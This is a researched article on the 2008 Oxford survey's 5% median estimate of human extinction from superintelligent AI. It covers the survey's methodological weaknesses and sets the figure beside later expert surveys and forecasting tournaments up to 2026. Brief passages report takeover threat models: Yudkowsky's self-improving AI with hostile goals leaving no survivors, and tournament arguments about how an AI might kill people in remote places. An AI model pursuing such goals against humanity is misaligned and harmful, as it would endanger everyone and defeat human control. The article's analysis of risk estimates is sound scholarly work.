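# The 2008 Oxford survey on global catastrophic risks and its 5% estimate of extinction from AI

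## The conference, the questionnaire and the answers

In July 2008, people at a conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks guessed how likely various disasters were to happen before 2100. Such risks threaten serious harm to human well-being on a global scale, whether or not anyone survives. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, a five-page report by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008), gives the results. The median answer was 19% for human extinction from any cause and 5% for extinction caused by superintelligent AI.

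Both authors worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University research group that studied large questions about humanity's future. Bostrom, a philosopher, founded it in 2005 and directed it; Sandberg was a research fellow. It closed on 16 April 2024, according to its closing statement. The institute was still tiny in 2008. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) counts three salaried researchers besides the director in the early years, when the ethics of human enhancement took up much of their time. He writes that AI was already among the dangers that most worried the staff, but not yet a core part of their academic work. That changed after the survey, when Bostrom started a book on existential risk after 2009 and its chapter on AI eventually grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014).

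### The conference

The meeting ran from 17 to 20 July at Oxford's Saïd Business School. The first evening included the launch of a book, also titled *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom had edited with the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković. James Hughes (2008), in *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford*, recalls that the two organised the conference to bring together some of the book's authors, including him.

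The Future of Humanity Institute's programme (2008) lists twenty-one lectures. Four were about space: David Morrison of NASA on cosmic impacts, Arnon Dar on exploding stars, William Napier on comets and asteroids, and Fred Adams on the far future of the universe. The virologist John Oxford spoke about the influenza pandemic of 1918, and Ali Nouri about biotechnology and its misuse. Joseph Cirincione spoke about nuclear war, and William Potter and Gary Ackerman about nuclear terrorism. Peter Taylor covered insurance, Dave Frame covered climate change, and Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist at CERN, covered the fear that new particle experiments might do harm. Much of the rest concerned judgement: how people misperceive rare disasters, why some groups are more inclined than others to believe in a coming catastrophe, and what to do when the chance of an error in a calculation is larger than the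 risk being calculated. Sandberg co-authored the talk on calculation errors.

The conference had one lecture on AI as a danger, "(Artificial) Intelligence: The Wild Card", which Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) gave at 10.25 on Sunday, the final morning. He had also spoken on Friday, but about rational thinking in general. After Sunday's coffee break, Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology spoke on molecular manufacturing. The Oxford Martin School's conference page (2008) names eleven topics and doesn't mention AI. Bostrom's opening remarks did not dwell on it either, according to the account in Reason's *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?* by Ronald Bailey, a science journalist whose travel the institute paid for. In that account, Bostrom named nuclear war,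 biotech plagues and nanotechnology arms races among the biggest risks.

The conference was open to anyone who paid a registration fee, and the Future of Humanity Institute's registration page (2008) listed a student rate of £40. In *Rationally considering the end of the world*, David Wood (2008) describes taking holiday from his job at Symbian, a maker of smartphone software, to attend. Bailey called the audience on the first evening "small" but gave no number.

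### The survey procedure

Sandberg and Bostrom describe the procedure in a single sentence. Conference participants received an informal survey asking for their "best guess" at the chance of different types of disaster before 2100. The results cover eight types, each at three levels of severity: at least 1 million dead, at least 1 billion dead, and human extinction. A separate figure covers extinction from any cause. Respondents could also add other risks and make recommendations to policymakers.

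The lowest of the three levels, a million deaths, is not clearly a global catastrophe. Under the rough definition on the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks* page (2008), a disaster that kills 10,000 people is too small to count and one that kills 10 million is large enough, with no exact line between the two.

Sandberg and Bostrom omit much that a reader would expect in a survey report. They do not say how many people received a form or how many answered, so there is no response rate. They do not give the respondents' fields or say how many were speakers, institute staff or ticket buyers with no other role. They do not reproduce the questionnaire, so the row labels and column headings are the only guide to what people read before answering. They also do not define superintelligent AI.

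They also do not give the day the forms went out. The Future of Humanity Institute's conference site records only that the survey took place during the conference. The day matters a little for the AI question, because someone who filled in the form on Saturday had not yet heard Yudkowsky's lecture on AI, while someone who did so on Sunday afternoon probably had.

An appendix comes closer to raw data by plotting the individual answers to each question as grey dots, shifted slightly so that they do not hide one another, with a bar at the median. The plots come without counts. Because Sandberg and Bostrom left out non-responses, counting the dots would show only how many people answered a given question, not how many forms were never returned. *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (Tickell, 2008), the institute's account of a policy meeting held the day after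 the conference, lists twenty-eight workshop participants, nearly all with their posts, but does not identify the survey's respondents.

### The answers

These are all the medians in the report, in its own order, from the highest extinction figure to the lowest.

| Risk, before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotech weapons (number killed) | 25% | 10% | 5% |
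| Superintelligent AI (total killed) | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars (total killed) | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars (total killed) | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Single biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Single biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism (total killed) | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
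| Overall risk of extinction | n/a | n/a | 19% |

The top row covers weapons made by molecular manufacturing, which Treder and Phoenix described in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008) as a prospective way of building powerful products atom by atom. According to Bailey's summary of their talk in Reason's *The End of Humanity*, they imagined desktop "nanofactories" that would turn simple raw materials into nearly any product, including weapons. Such weapons would be far more powerful than existing ones, which would give whoever had them a strong reason to strike first, and Phoenix thought attack looked much easier than defence. Both men expected the technology within a couple of decades. The survey had a separate row for a nanotech accident, which respondents thought much less dangerous than the weapons. Sandberg and Bostrom do not describe what such an accident would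 involve.

The rows for wars, nuclear terrorism and AI cover the total number of people killed by each cause up to 2100, while those for pandemics and nanotech accidents cover only the single worst event. The 98% estimate for wars is therefore less startling than it looks, because the threshold was only a million deaths from all wars, including civil wars, over more than ninety years.

The rows also overlap, because nuclear wars are wars, and so would be a war fought with molecular nanotech weapons. It may be partly luck that the eight extinction medians add up to about 17.6%, close to the overall 19%. The sum counts some risks twice, the 19% also had to cover dangers that were not on the list, and the median of a sum does not generally equal the sum of the medians.

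Some answers fit what the speakers had told the audience. Potter found it hard to think of a plausible way for terrorists to wipe out humanity with stolen nuclear material, according to Michael Brooks's report for *New Scientist*, *The end of the world is not nigh* (2008), and nuclear terrorism has the lowest extinction median in the table. The overall figure of 19% is harder to reconcile with Brooks's cheerful report that the experts thought the world was handling its major risks well. This may be partly because he set aside nanotechnology and AI, the two subjects at the top of the extinction column, as threats that nobody could yet quantify.

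Sandberg's own impression was closer to the table. In his blog post *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008), written four days after the conference closed, he named the top existential concerns as bioweapons, nanoweapons, superintelligence and "other bangs", meaning extinction events that nobody had thought of yet. He added that all were improbable at the time but likely to grow more dangerous.

### The AI row

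The median estimates for superintelligent AI are 10% for a disaster that kills at least a million people, 5% for one that kills at least a billion, and 5% for extinction. The extinction figure ties with nanotech weapons as the highest for any single risk, but the million-death figure is the second lowest, above only the one for a nanotech accident.

A disaster that kills everyone also counts as one that kills a billion people and one that kills a million. Dividing the extinction figure by the 1-million figure therefore gives a rough idea of how likely respondents thought a large disaster was to end in extinction. The result is a half for AI, a fifth for nanotech weapons, a fifteenth for engineered pandemics (2% against 30%), about a twenty-fifth for wars (4% against 98%), and less than a thousandth for natural pandemics. The AI median is the same for a billion deaths as for extinction. On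 this reading, superintelligent AI either kills few people or none, or it kills everyone, with little in between.

Yudkowsky described a similar scenario in his lecture, according to Bailey. An AI with access to its own source code could improve itself very quickly. If its goals were hostile to human survival, there would be no final battle, nowhere to hide and no second attempt. A pandemic or a war tends to leave survivors somewhere, but an AI that could find them might leave none. The report contains no reasons for any of the numbers, so it is impossible to know whether the respondents had this argument in mind.

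The ratio of the two medians can also differ from the median of the respondents' own ratios. For example, three respondents might put the chance of a million deaths from AI at 5%, 10% and 50%, and the chance of extinction from AI at 5%, 1% and 10% respectively. The medians are 10% and 5%, as in the survey, and their ratio is a half. But the respondents' own ratios are 1, 0.1 and 0.2, so the middle one thinks an AI disaster of that size would end in extinction only one time in five. The published medians cannot be used to check whether the real answers look like this, because that would require matching each person's two answers. The gap between AI and pandemics is wide enough that the all-or-nothing reading is probably broadly right, but the respondents did not give the figure of one half themselves.

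Three points about the wording also bear on what the 5% means.

"Superintelligent AI" usually means AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. No definition is on record, so respondents could have had different things in mind, from a machine somewhat more capable than humans to the self-improving one in Yudkowsky's lecture. The label seems to exclude deaths from weaker AI, such as an accident with an automated weapon.

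The 5% estimate is for human extinction, which is narrower than existential catastrophe, Bostrom's term for extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. If AI took permanent control but left people alive, that would be an existential catastrophe, but it would not count toward the last column of the table, which is headed "Human extinction". Sandberg and Bostrom use the phrase "existential catastrophe" only once, in a passage about cutting nuclear arsenals.

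The 5% is an unconditional estimate, so it already includes any doubts respondents had in 2008 that superintelligent AI would exist by 2100. Suppose a respondent answered 5% and thought such AI had a 50% chance of arriving by then. That would imply a 10% chance of extinction if it did arrive. If the respondent thought it had only a 10% chance of arriving, the implied chance of extinction would be 50%. The report has no figure for whether or when respondents expected such AI, so readers cannot convert the 5% into an estimate of how dangerous the technology would be once built.

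Nanotech weapons tied with AI for the highest median estimate of extinction risk and had higher figures at both lower levels of severity. A reader in 2008 who ranked the dangers by this table would have had at least as much reason to worry about nanotech weapons as about AI.

### Added risks and advice

Sandberg and Bostrom note that the list of eight was not meant to include all the biggest risks. The table has no row for climate change, or for asteroids or comets, although four of the twenty-one lectures were about space. Respondents wrote these in, along with other risks, but without probabilities. Several people named climate change, a totalitarian world government, shortages of resources, ecological breakdown, and "other risks", some specified and some unknowable. The remaining suggestions range from genocide and electromagnetic pulses to contamination brought back by space probes and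 a decline in quality assurance.

The respondents agreed most readily on policies for older dangers. Several argued for nuclear disarmament, or at least fewer weapons and smaller stocks of highly enriched uranium, the material needed for a crude nuclear bomb. Defences against the misuse of biotechnology drew much interest, and one option discussed was a global body on catastrophic risk, similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Respondents were split on AI, nanotechnology and the enhancement of human cognition. Some wanted governments to avoid funding such work, while others wanted crash programmes so that the technologies would end up in the right hands, people would understand the risks, and the technologies could be used against other catastrophes.

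## How far the answers can be trusted

Sandberg and Bostrom warn readers directly below their table to take the results "with a grain of salt". One reason is that they omitted non-responses, although some people may have left a line blank because they thought the risk was zero. They also think many cognitive biases probably affected the answers, including unpacking bias and the availability heuristic, along with "old-fashioned optimism and pessimism". They do not estimate how large these effects were, or whether they made the medians too high or too low.

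Sandberg and Bostrom's warning is about how people answer such questions. They do not mention that the respondents had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophes, or that the attendees might have influenced one another there. Others raised those objections later.

Sandberg was blunter in his blog post *Yaaay! We're doomed!*, where he warned that simply asking people for likelihoods invites cognitive biases, politics and "mixing up probability with concern". He added that even a sensible estimate has a decent chance of being wrong. The post sums up the week's talks and doesn't mention the survey, so this is a general warning about a method he had just used rather than a judgment of his own results.

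A respondent who thought governments were neglecting AI could say so in the space for policy advice, but could also have given a higher percentage to make the point. Political motives can also lower estimates. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, cite Martin Hellman, who deliberately understated the chance of nuclear war because he thought more people would then take his figure seriously.

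### Blank answers

An example with invented numbers shows how much omitting the blank answers could change the median. Suppose thirteen people return the form. Nine put the chance of extinction from AI at 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 50%, and four leave the line blank. The median (the middle answer) of the nine is 5%. If all four blanks meant zero, the median of all thirteen is 2%. If those four people had no opinion, it was right to leave them out and publish 5%.

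If a third of respondents leave a line blank and all of them mean zero, the corrected median is the 25th percentile of the answers given. If more than half leave it blank and mean zero, the corrected median is zero.

Some respondents may have left a line blank when they meant zero, and this probably affects some rows more than others. Hardly anyone could have believed there was no chance of a million war deaths before 2100, but someone who regarded superintelligent AI or molecular nanotech weapons as science fiction might well have skipped those lines. If the missing zeros distort the extinction column, they most likely inflate the estimates for these two risks, which are the highest in the column. Sandberg and Bostrom don't report the number of blanks, so the size of the correction is unknown.

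### Unpacking bias

The idea of unpacking comes from *Support Theory* (1994), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler. On their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves, and a more detailed description usually gets a higher probability. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" seems more likely than "death from an accident", although the two mean the same thing. The detail reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes the ones they had already considered stand out more. As a result, when people judge the parts of an event separately, their probabilities tend to add up to more than the probability they give the whole.

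Doctors also give a set of possibilities a higher total probability when more of them are named. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a list with three more diagnoses named before "none of the above". On the short list, "none of the above" got 50% on average. On the long list, the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above" covered the same possibilities but together got 69%. The average for gastroenteritis was 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

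In another of their experiments, 52 physicians in Tel Aviv each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes for a heart attack patient: death in hospital, death within a year of leaving, survival for one to ten years, or survival for more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, so the average estimates should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 164%.

Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that the probabilities people assign to just two complementary possibilities can add up to more or less than 100%, whereas support theory implies that they add up to exactly 100%.

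If unpacking bias were strong in the Oxford survey, the separate extinction risks might be expected to add up to more than the overall figure. They don't: the sum is the 17.6% already mentioned, against 19% overall. Simple addition slightly overstates the combined risk, because humanity can go extinct only once. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one of them causing extinction is one minus the chance of escaping all eight:

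1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.9997) ≈ 16.4%

Without the separate row for nuclear war, which the row for all wars already covers, the result is about 15.6%.

To bring the total up to 19%, the risks missing from the list, including those respondents wrote in and those nobody thought of, would need a combined 3–4% chance of causing extinction. That looks low next to 5% for nanotech weapons alone, especially as Sandberg listed unforeseen events among the top concerns at the conference. This remainder resembles "none of the above", which the doctors gave too little weight when the possibilities it covered were not named. So the table may contain some unpacking bias even though the estimates for individual risks do not add up to more than the overall estimate.

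The answers on weapons and wars may be another sign of this effect. The median estimate for extinction is 5% from nanotech weapons but 4% from all wars, although most people would probably picture such weapons being used in a war. The answers are not strictly contradictory, since terrorists or a lone attacker might use the weapons in peacetime. But support theory would lead one to expect this kind of result, where a specific danger scores higher than the broad category that mostly contains it. The overlap also makes it uncertain how much risk is left for unlisted dangers. If every war that caused extinction involved nanotech weapons, the war row would add nothing, the listed risks would combine to about 12%, and the unlisted ones would need to contribute about 8%.

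All this arithmetic is rough, because medians do not add up the way one person's answers do. If three people each put a different one of three dangers at 10% and the other two at zero, the median for every danger is zero, although each person's total is 10%. If each person instead puts a different danger at zero and the other two at 5%, all three medians are 5%. Those medians add up to 15%, although each person's total is still 10%. Medians can therefore hide unpacking bias or create a false appearance of it. Because blank answers were omitted, the medians in different rows may also come from slightly different groups of people.

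The survey's design is a bigger obstacle. Redelmeier and colleagues gave the short and long lists to different doctors. In Oxford, the same people seem to have estimated both the separate risks and the total. If the overall question came last on the form, as it does in the published table, respondents had just read a list of eight dangers, and some may have added up their own answers. The total would then match the sum of the separate risks even if both were biased. A proper test would need a separate group who saw only the overall question.

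The way the form listed risks could have biased the AI estimate up or down. Giving AI its own row probably produced a higher estimate than leaving it among "other risks" would have. But AI had only one row, while nanotechnology had two. If the form had listed several ways AI might kill everyone, the total could well have been above 5%.

### Availability, optimism and the form of the question

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006), a draft of a chapter in the book launched at the conference, discusses such errors. It is hard to tell which way availability moved the AI estimate. There have been many wars and epidemics but no disaster caused by superintelligent AI, which should lower the estimate. However, hostile machines are common in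 films, and a recent lecture on the subject would have made an AI disaster easier to imagine.

Respondents' general optimism or pessimism matters less when comparing risks within the table. A pessimistic respondent probably gave high answers for most risks, which would raise the estimates more than it would change their order.

The way a question asks for a probability can greatly change the answer. The comments under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about a later forecasting tournament, discuss whether people answer differently in odds than in percentages. In a survey connected with that tournament, college graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100. When the question was changed to include examples of very low probabilities and ask for odds, the median fell to about 1 in 15 million. Either change could have caused the drop. The Oxford respondents were at least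 willing to give small numbers for other risks, with median extinction estimates of 0.05% for natural pandemics and 0.03% for nuclear terrorism, compared with 5% for AI.

### Who chose to answer

The most obvious objection to the survey is that its respondents were self-selected. Commenters raised this on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning, under *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, a post that was online by August 2010. (SIAI was the Singularity Institute.) After one commenter cited the Oxford medians, others pointed out that the respondents thought these risks important enough to attend a conference about them. Such people would tend to give unusually high estimates.

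Selection bias is a serious problem for the survey because its respondents were attendees at a conference on global catastrophic risks. Someone who puts the chance of extinction this century at one in a million has little reason to buy a ticket and give up several days. Attendees also chose whether to fill in the form, and those most worried may have been the most eager to do it.

One reply in the exchange was that most attendees were not AI specialists but experts on asteroids, nuclear weapons, bioweapons, astrophysics and other subjects. On this argument, if people mainly exaggerate the danger they work on, the estimates for other risks should have been inflated, yet the AI median was more than a quarter of the median for overall risk. The conference programme gives this some support, since only one of its twenty-one lectures was on AI as a danger. But the programme lists speakers, not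 respondents. People interested in one speculative technology are also often interested in others, so those who came to hear about molecular manufacturing may have been readier than most to believe in superintelligent AI. The reply makes it less likely that AI specialists drove the 5%, but it doesn't show that the sample was representative of any wider group.

Another commenter suggested that outsiders might dismiss extinction without thinking about it, and that estimates rise as people learn more. On this view, the attendees gave high numbers because they knew the most. There is some evidence for the claim about dismissal. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024), a review first published in 2020, describes David Manheim's unpublished interviews with experts in infectious disease. The experts initially disputed that a natural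 disease could kill a billion people. Manheim asked them for a fundamental reason why not and had them think through what such a disease would have to be like. After that, only one still called it impossible, and the others gave useful estimates that agreed reasonably well.

Those experts, however, could draw on a long record of real epidemics. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objects to estimates of extinction from AI in general, because there is no reference class, a set of similar past events from which to estimate how likely it is. In 2008, learning more about the danger mostly meant hearing more arguments, and it is less clear that this makes people's estimates more accurate. Because the survey covered one self-selected group, it cannot separate the effect of what respondents knew from the effect of who chose to take part.

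### Shared lectures and conversation

Pooling many guesses works best when people make their mistakes independently. Rowe and Beard explain this with the Condorcet jury theorem, a result about groups deciding whether something is true. Suppose each person is right 60% of the time and decides independently. A majority of three people is then right about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 people about 98% of the time. If all 101 copy one speaker, they are right only as often as that speaker. The theorem also assumes that each person has some evidence pointing towards the truth, and adding people does not help without it.

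A median, like a vote, is more reliable when people's errors are independent. Beard and colleagues note that researchers often run such surveys at conferences, where it is hard to rule out participants influencing one another. An anonymous online form might help, but perhaps not enough in a field where most people know each other. They also warn that discussion can move a group towards its most extreme views instead of towards the middle.

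The Oxford respondents may have heard many of the same lectures, and according to Sandberg's post, probability came up in practically every disagreement. A lecture on how often large asteroids hit the Earth should improve the audience's answers about asteroids. Shared lectures are more of a problem when everyone relies on the same person's argument. Yudkowsky gave the only lecture on the danger from AI, so many of the AI answers could have been reactions to him, and even a large number of forms would then contain few independent opinions. This could only have happened if people heard the lecture, or talked to someone who already knew the argument, before they filled in the form.

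### Opinion surveys compared with other methods

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of disasters that might cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The Oxford estimates were among them. Of the sources they examined, 45% relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on AI.

They then rated ten methods on four criteria, from very low to high. Rigour is how well a method uses the limited evidence. Uncertainty is how well it measures doubt and counters bias. Accessibility is how easily a small research group could use it. Utility is how credible and helpful the results are for purposes such as policy. These are their ratings for four of the ten methods.

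| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Simple opinion survey | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Prediction market | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured questioning of experts | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

The Oxford survey belongs in the second row, but Beard and colleagues rated the method in general and did not score the survey itself. They complain that many surveys show little concern for the diversity of participants, statistical rigour or the measurement of uncertainty. Much of this criticism applies to the Oxford report, which also did not measure how confident participants were, although its plots show how far their answers varied. The ratings are themselves informal expert judgments, so they are only a rough guide.

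Beard and colleagues also point out that medians from different questions cannot be combined reliably. The median chance that superintelligence arrives, multiplied by the median chance that it would then cause extinction, can differ substantially from the group's median for extinction from superintelligence. One LessWrong commenter wished the Oxford survey had also asked whether AI would be developed by 2100. Even with that question, the published medians would not have given a reliable estimate of the chance of extinction if AI were developed.

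The structured methods that Beard and colleagues prefer try to improve people's judgments before combining them. In the Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer a set of questions and give their reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, those with extreme answers have to justify them, and everyone can then revise their estimates in one or more further rounds. In the newer IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate), participants can argue directly, without aiming for consensus, and then submit their final estimates anonymously. Training can also help. Beard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an hour of practice in probabilistic reasoning noticeably improved people's forecasts.

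A structured exercise such as a Delphi panel would not have turned the 5% into a measurement. Panelists can share the same bias, and pressure to agree can hide real differences. Even the forecasters with the best records in a large forecasting project became much less accurate when predicting more than a year ahead, and the Oxford question covered over ninety years. But a structured exercise would have recorded the respondents' reasons, which would have shown whether they were thinking of the same kind of AI.

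Better methods take more time and money. In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), a response to the risk researcher Seth Baum, Beard, Rowe and Fox accept that there is a trade-off between rigour and accessibility, but argue that researchers could easily improve on both. The organisers of the Oxford survey could have improved it at little expense by adding a "no opinion" box to tell blanks from zeros, asking for each respondent's field, and handing out the forms on the first evening, before the lectures began.

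## Later surveys set beside the 5% figure

Two large surveys of AI researchers, in 2016 and 2023, also produced medians of 5%, but their questions covered more than extinction and most set no deadline. A 2022 forecasting tournament used nearly the same question as the Oxford survey, and the estimates were lower, at 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts.

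### The 2011 conference survey

In January 2011 Sandberg and Bostrom, who also wrote the 2008 Oxford report, surveyed attendees at another of their institute's conferences, this one on machine intelligence. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) includes much of what they had left out in 2008. It reports 35 completed forms, a response rate of about 41%. Eight respondents worked in AI and robotics, eight in computer science and engineering, six in philosophy, and the rest in other academic fields and business. The paper also reprints the questionnaire, which defines human-level machine intelligence as one that can replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks.

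Sandberg and Bostrom used respondents' recorded fields to compare AI specialists' answers with everyone else's. They found no significant difference, although a fairly large one could go undetected in samples this small. They also noted that some respondents had come in groups and presumably shared views, and they judged the survey to have "limited reliability and validity". In *When will we get our robot overlords?*, a post on his blog under the name Anders3 (2011), Sandberg wrote that the survey "doesn't prove anything in particular".

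The 2011 survey asked how good or bad the ultimate consequences of human-level machine intelligence would be, with five options from "extremely good" to "extremely bad/existential catastrophe". It did not ask about extinction by 2100, so it can neither confirm nor contradict the 5% figure. Sandberg and Bostrom describe the answers without giving a percentage for the worst option. Many respondents put a lot of weight on both extremes, so the split came mostly from individual uncertainty rather than disagreement between optimists and pessimists.

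The survey did ask when such machines would arrive. The median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2028, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2150.

### Polls that assumed advanced AI would arrive

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent an online questionnaire to 549 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies. They asked respondents to assume that machines would at some point be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical human, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. Respondents gave "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" 18% on average.

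That average depends heavily on who replied. The largest group, with 72 of the 170 replies, had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities, and averaged 24%. People from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI averaged 18%, the field's most cited authors 8%, and members of the Greek AI association 6%. Weighted by size, the last two groups together averaged about 7%. Conference audiences in this poll were far more worried than the researchers Müller and Bostrom approached for their standing in the field, which is a reason to suspect that the Oxford audience's answers were high too.

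Refusals may also have affected the result. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not answered and got three more replies. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected high-level machine intelligence later, but three replies are too few to be sure.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues chose their sample more carefully for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In 2016 they contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. The invitation didn't mention the survey's subject, and 352 people, about a fifth, replied. Respondents and non-respondents were similar in seniority, citations, gender and country of origin, though their opinions about AI could still have differed.

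In the *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which the research group AI Impacts ran with academic collaborators, the median probability for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5%. Respondents had to assume that machines would at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then judge the effect on humanity "in the long run". Human extinction was only an example of an extremely bad outcome, so respondents could count other disasters as well. On its page about the survey, AI Impacts calls a 5% answer from scientists about their own field worthy of note, but adds that it could turn out to be "misuse of small probabilities".

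### Surveys from 2021 to 2023

Researchers who study the dangers of AI gave much higher numbers. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute surveyed researchers who work on long-term AI questions and got 44 replies. He asked for the chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30%. The question had no deadline and included futures in which people survive.

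Michael Aird, who collected published estimates of existential risk, was puzzled that the result was so far above earlier ones, including the Oxford figure. The Oxford question covered only extinction and only superintelligent AI, but he guessed that the 2008 respondents would have seen this as more than half of the existential risk from AI. If so, the narrower wording could not explain the gap. He suspected that Bensinger's survey had somehow attracted pessimists or made people readier to give high answers. Bensinger's colleagues were part of the reason. They made up about a fifth of the respondents who named an employer, and their median was 70%. But respondents who named other employers still had a median of 26%.

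In October 2023, AI Impacts repeated its survey of AI researchers on a larger scale, with 2,778 participants (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the findings. One question asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because some people gave very high answers. It is close to Müller and Bostrom's 18%, which is also a mean, so much of the apparent gap between 18% and 5% may come from comparing a mean with a median.

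Other versions of the question got similar answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes four, three with a median of 5% and one with 10%, and cites the agreement as a sign that the finding is robust. One version asked only about the next 100 years, making it closer to the Oxford question. The agreement could also mean that 5% is a convenient answer for something unlikely but worrying, whatever the exact wording. Answers also varied widely around the median, with roughly 40% of respondents putting the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

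The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a better match for the Oxford survey, because it asked about extinction, set the same deadline of 2100 and did not assume that advanced AI would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute organised the tournament for 169 people, some of them experts and the others "superforecasters", who had made unusually accurate short-term predictions. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their estimates over several months. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so the institute rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say.

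Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.38%, and AI experts 3%, that AI would kill everyone or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. This outcome is slightly broader than extinction, so their medians for extinction alone would, if anything, be a little further below the Oxford survey's 5%.

The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI and from nuclear war were both about a thirteenth of the Oxford medians. For nuclear war, the figures were 0.074% and 1%. Both groups therefore rated AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to wipe out humanity, so the superforecasters were not especially dismissive of AI compared with nuclear war. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports the tournament's medians for extinction from any cause as 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, compared with 19% in the Oxford survey.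 Much of the disagreement seems to be about how easily humanity could die out at all.

The teams' written arguments support this reading. They disagreed about whether sufficiently advanced AI would come in time, and also about whether it could kill everyone. Sceptics argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. Others answered that an AI could use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or some new technology, and might need to succeed only once.

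Further discussion did not resolve such disagreements. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. When opinions differ this much, a survey's median can depend more on how many people from each group take part than on what they know.

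### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The most useful recent figures come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute questions regularly. In May and June 2026, it asked about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability of this by 2100 as 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Because 10% of humanity is now more than 800 million people, the closest comparison is the Oxford survey's estimate for at least a billion deaths from AI. That estimate was 5%, the same as its estimate for extinction, and lies between the two new figures.

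Other recent numbers look more alarming, partly because they measure something else. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over the years 2025 to 2030. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if current practices continued. The examples of a catastrophic outcome were a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, and an event can cause losses that large without killing anyone. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI, but people with very different estimates of the risk can share that policy preference.

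Individual researchers' estimates reached a wide audience in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more for an AI catastrophe. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, reports one such estimate, for the next decade only. These estimates come from people who chose to speak publicly, so they do not show what a typical researcher thinks.

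*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median answer in the 40–60% range from the audience at a public Harvard event on existential risk from AI, surveyed before it began. The question was adapted from the 2023 survey, in which the researchers' median was 5%. The paper names self-selection as one likely reason for the difference, along with changes to the question and more than two years of progress in AI.

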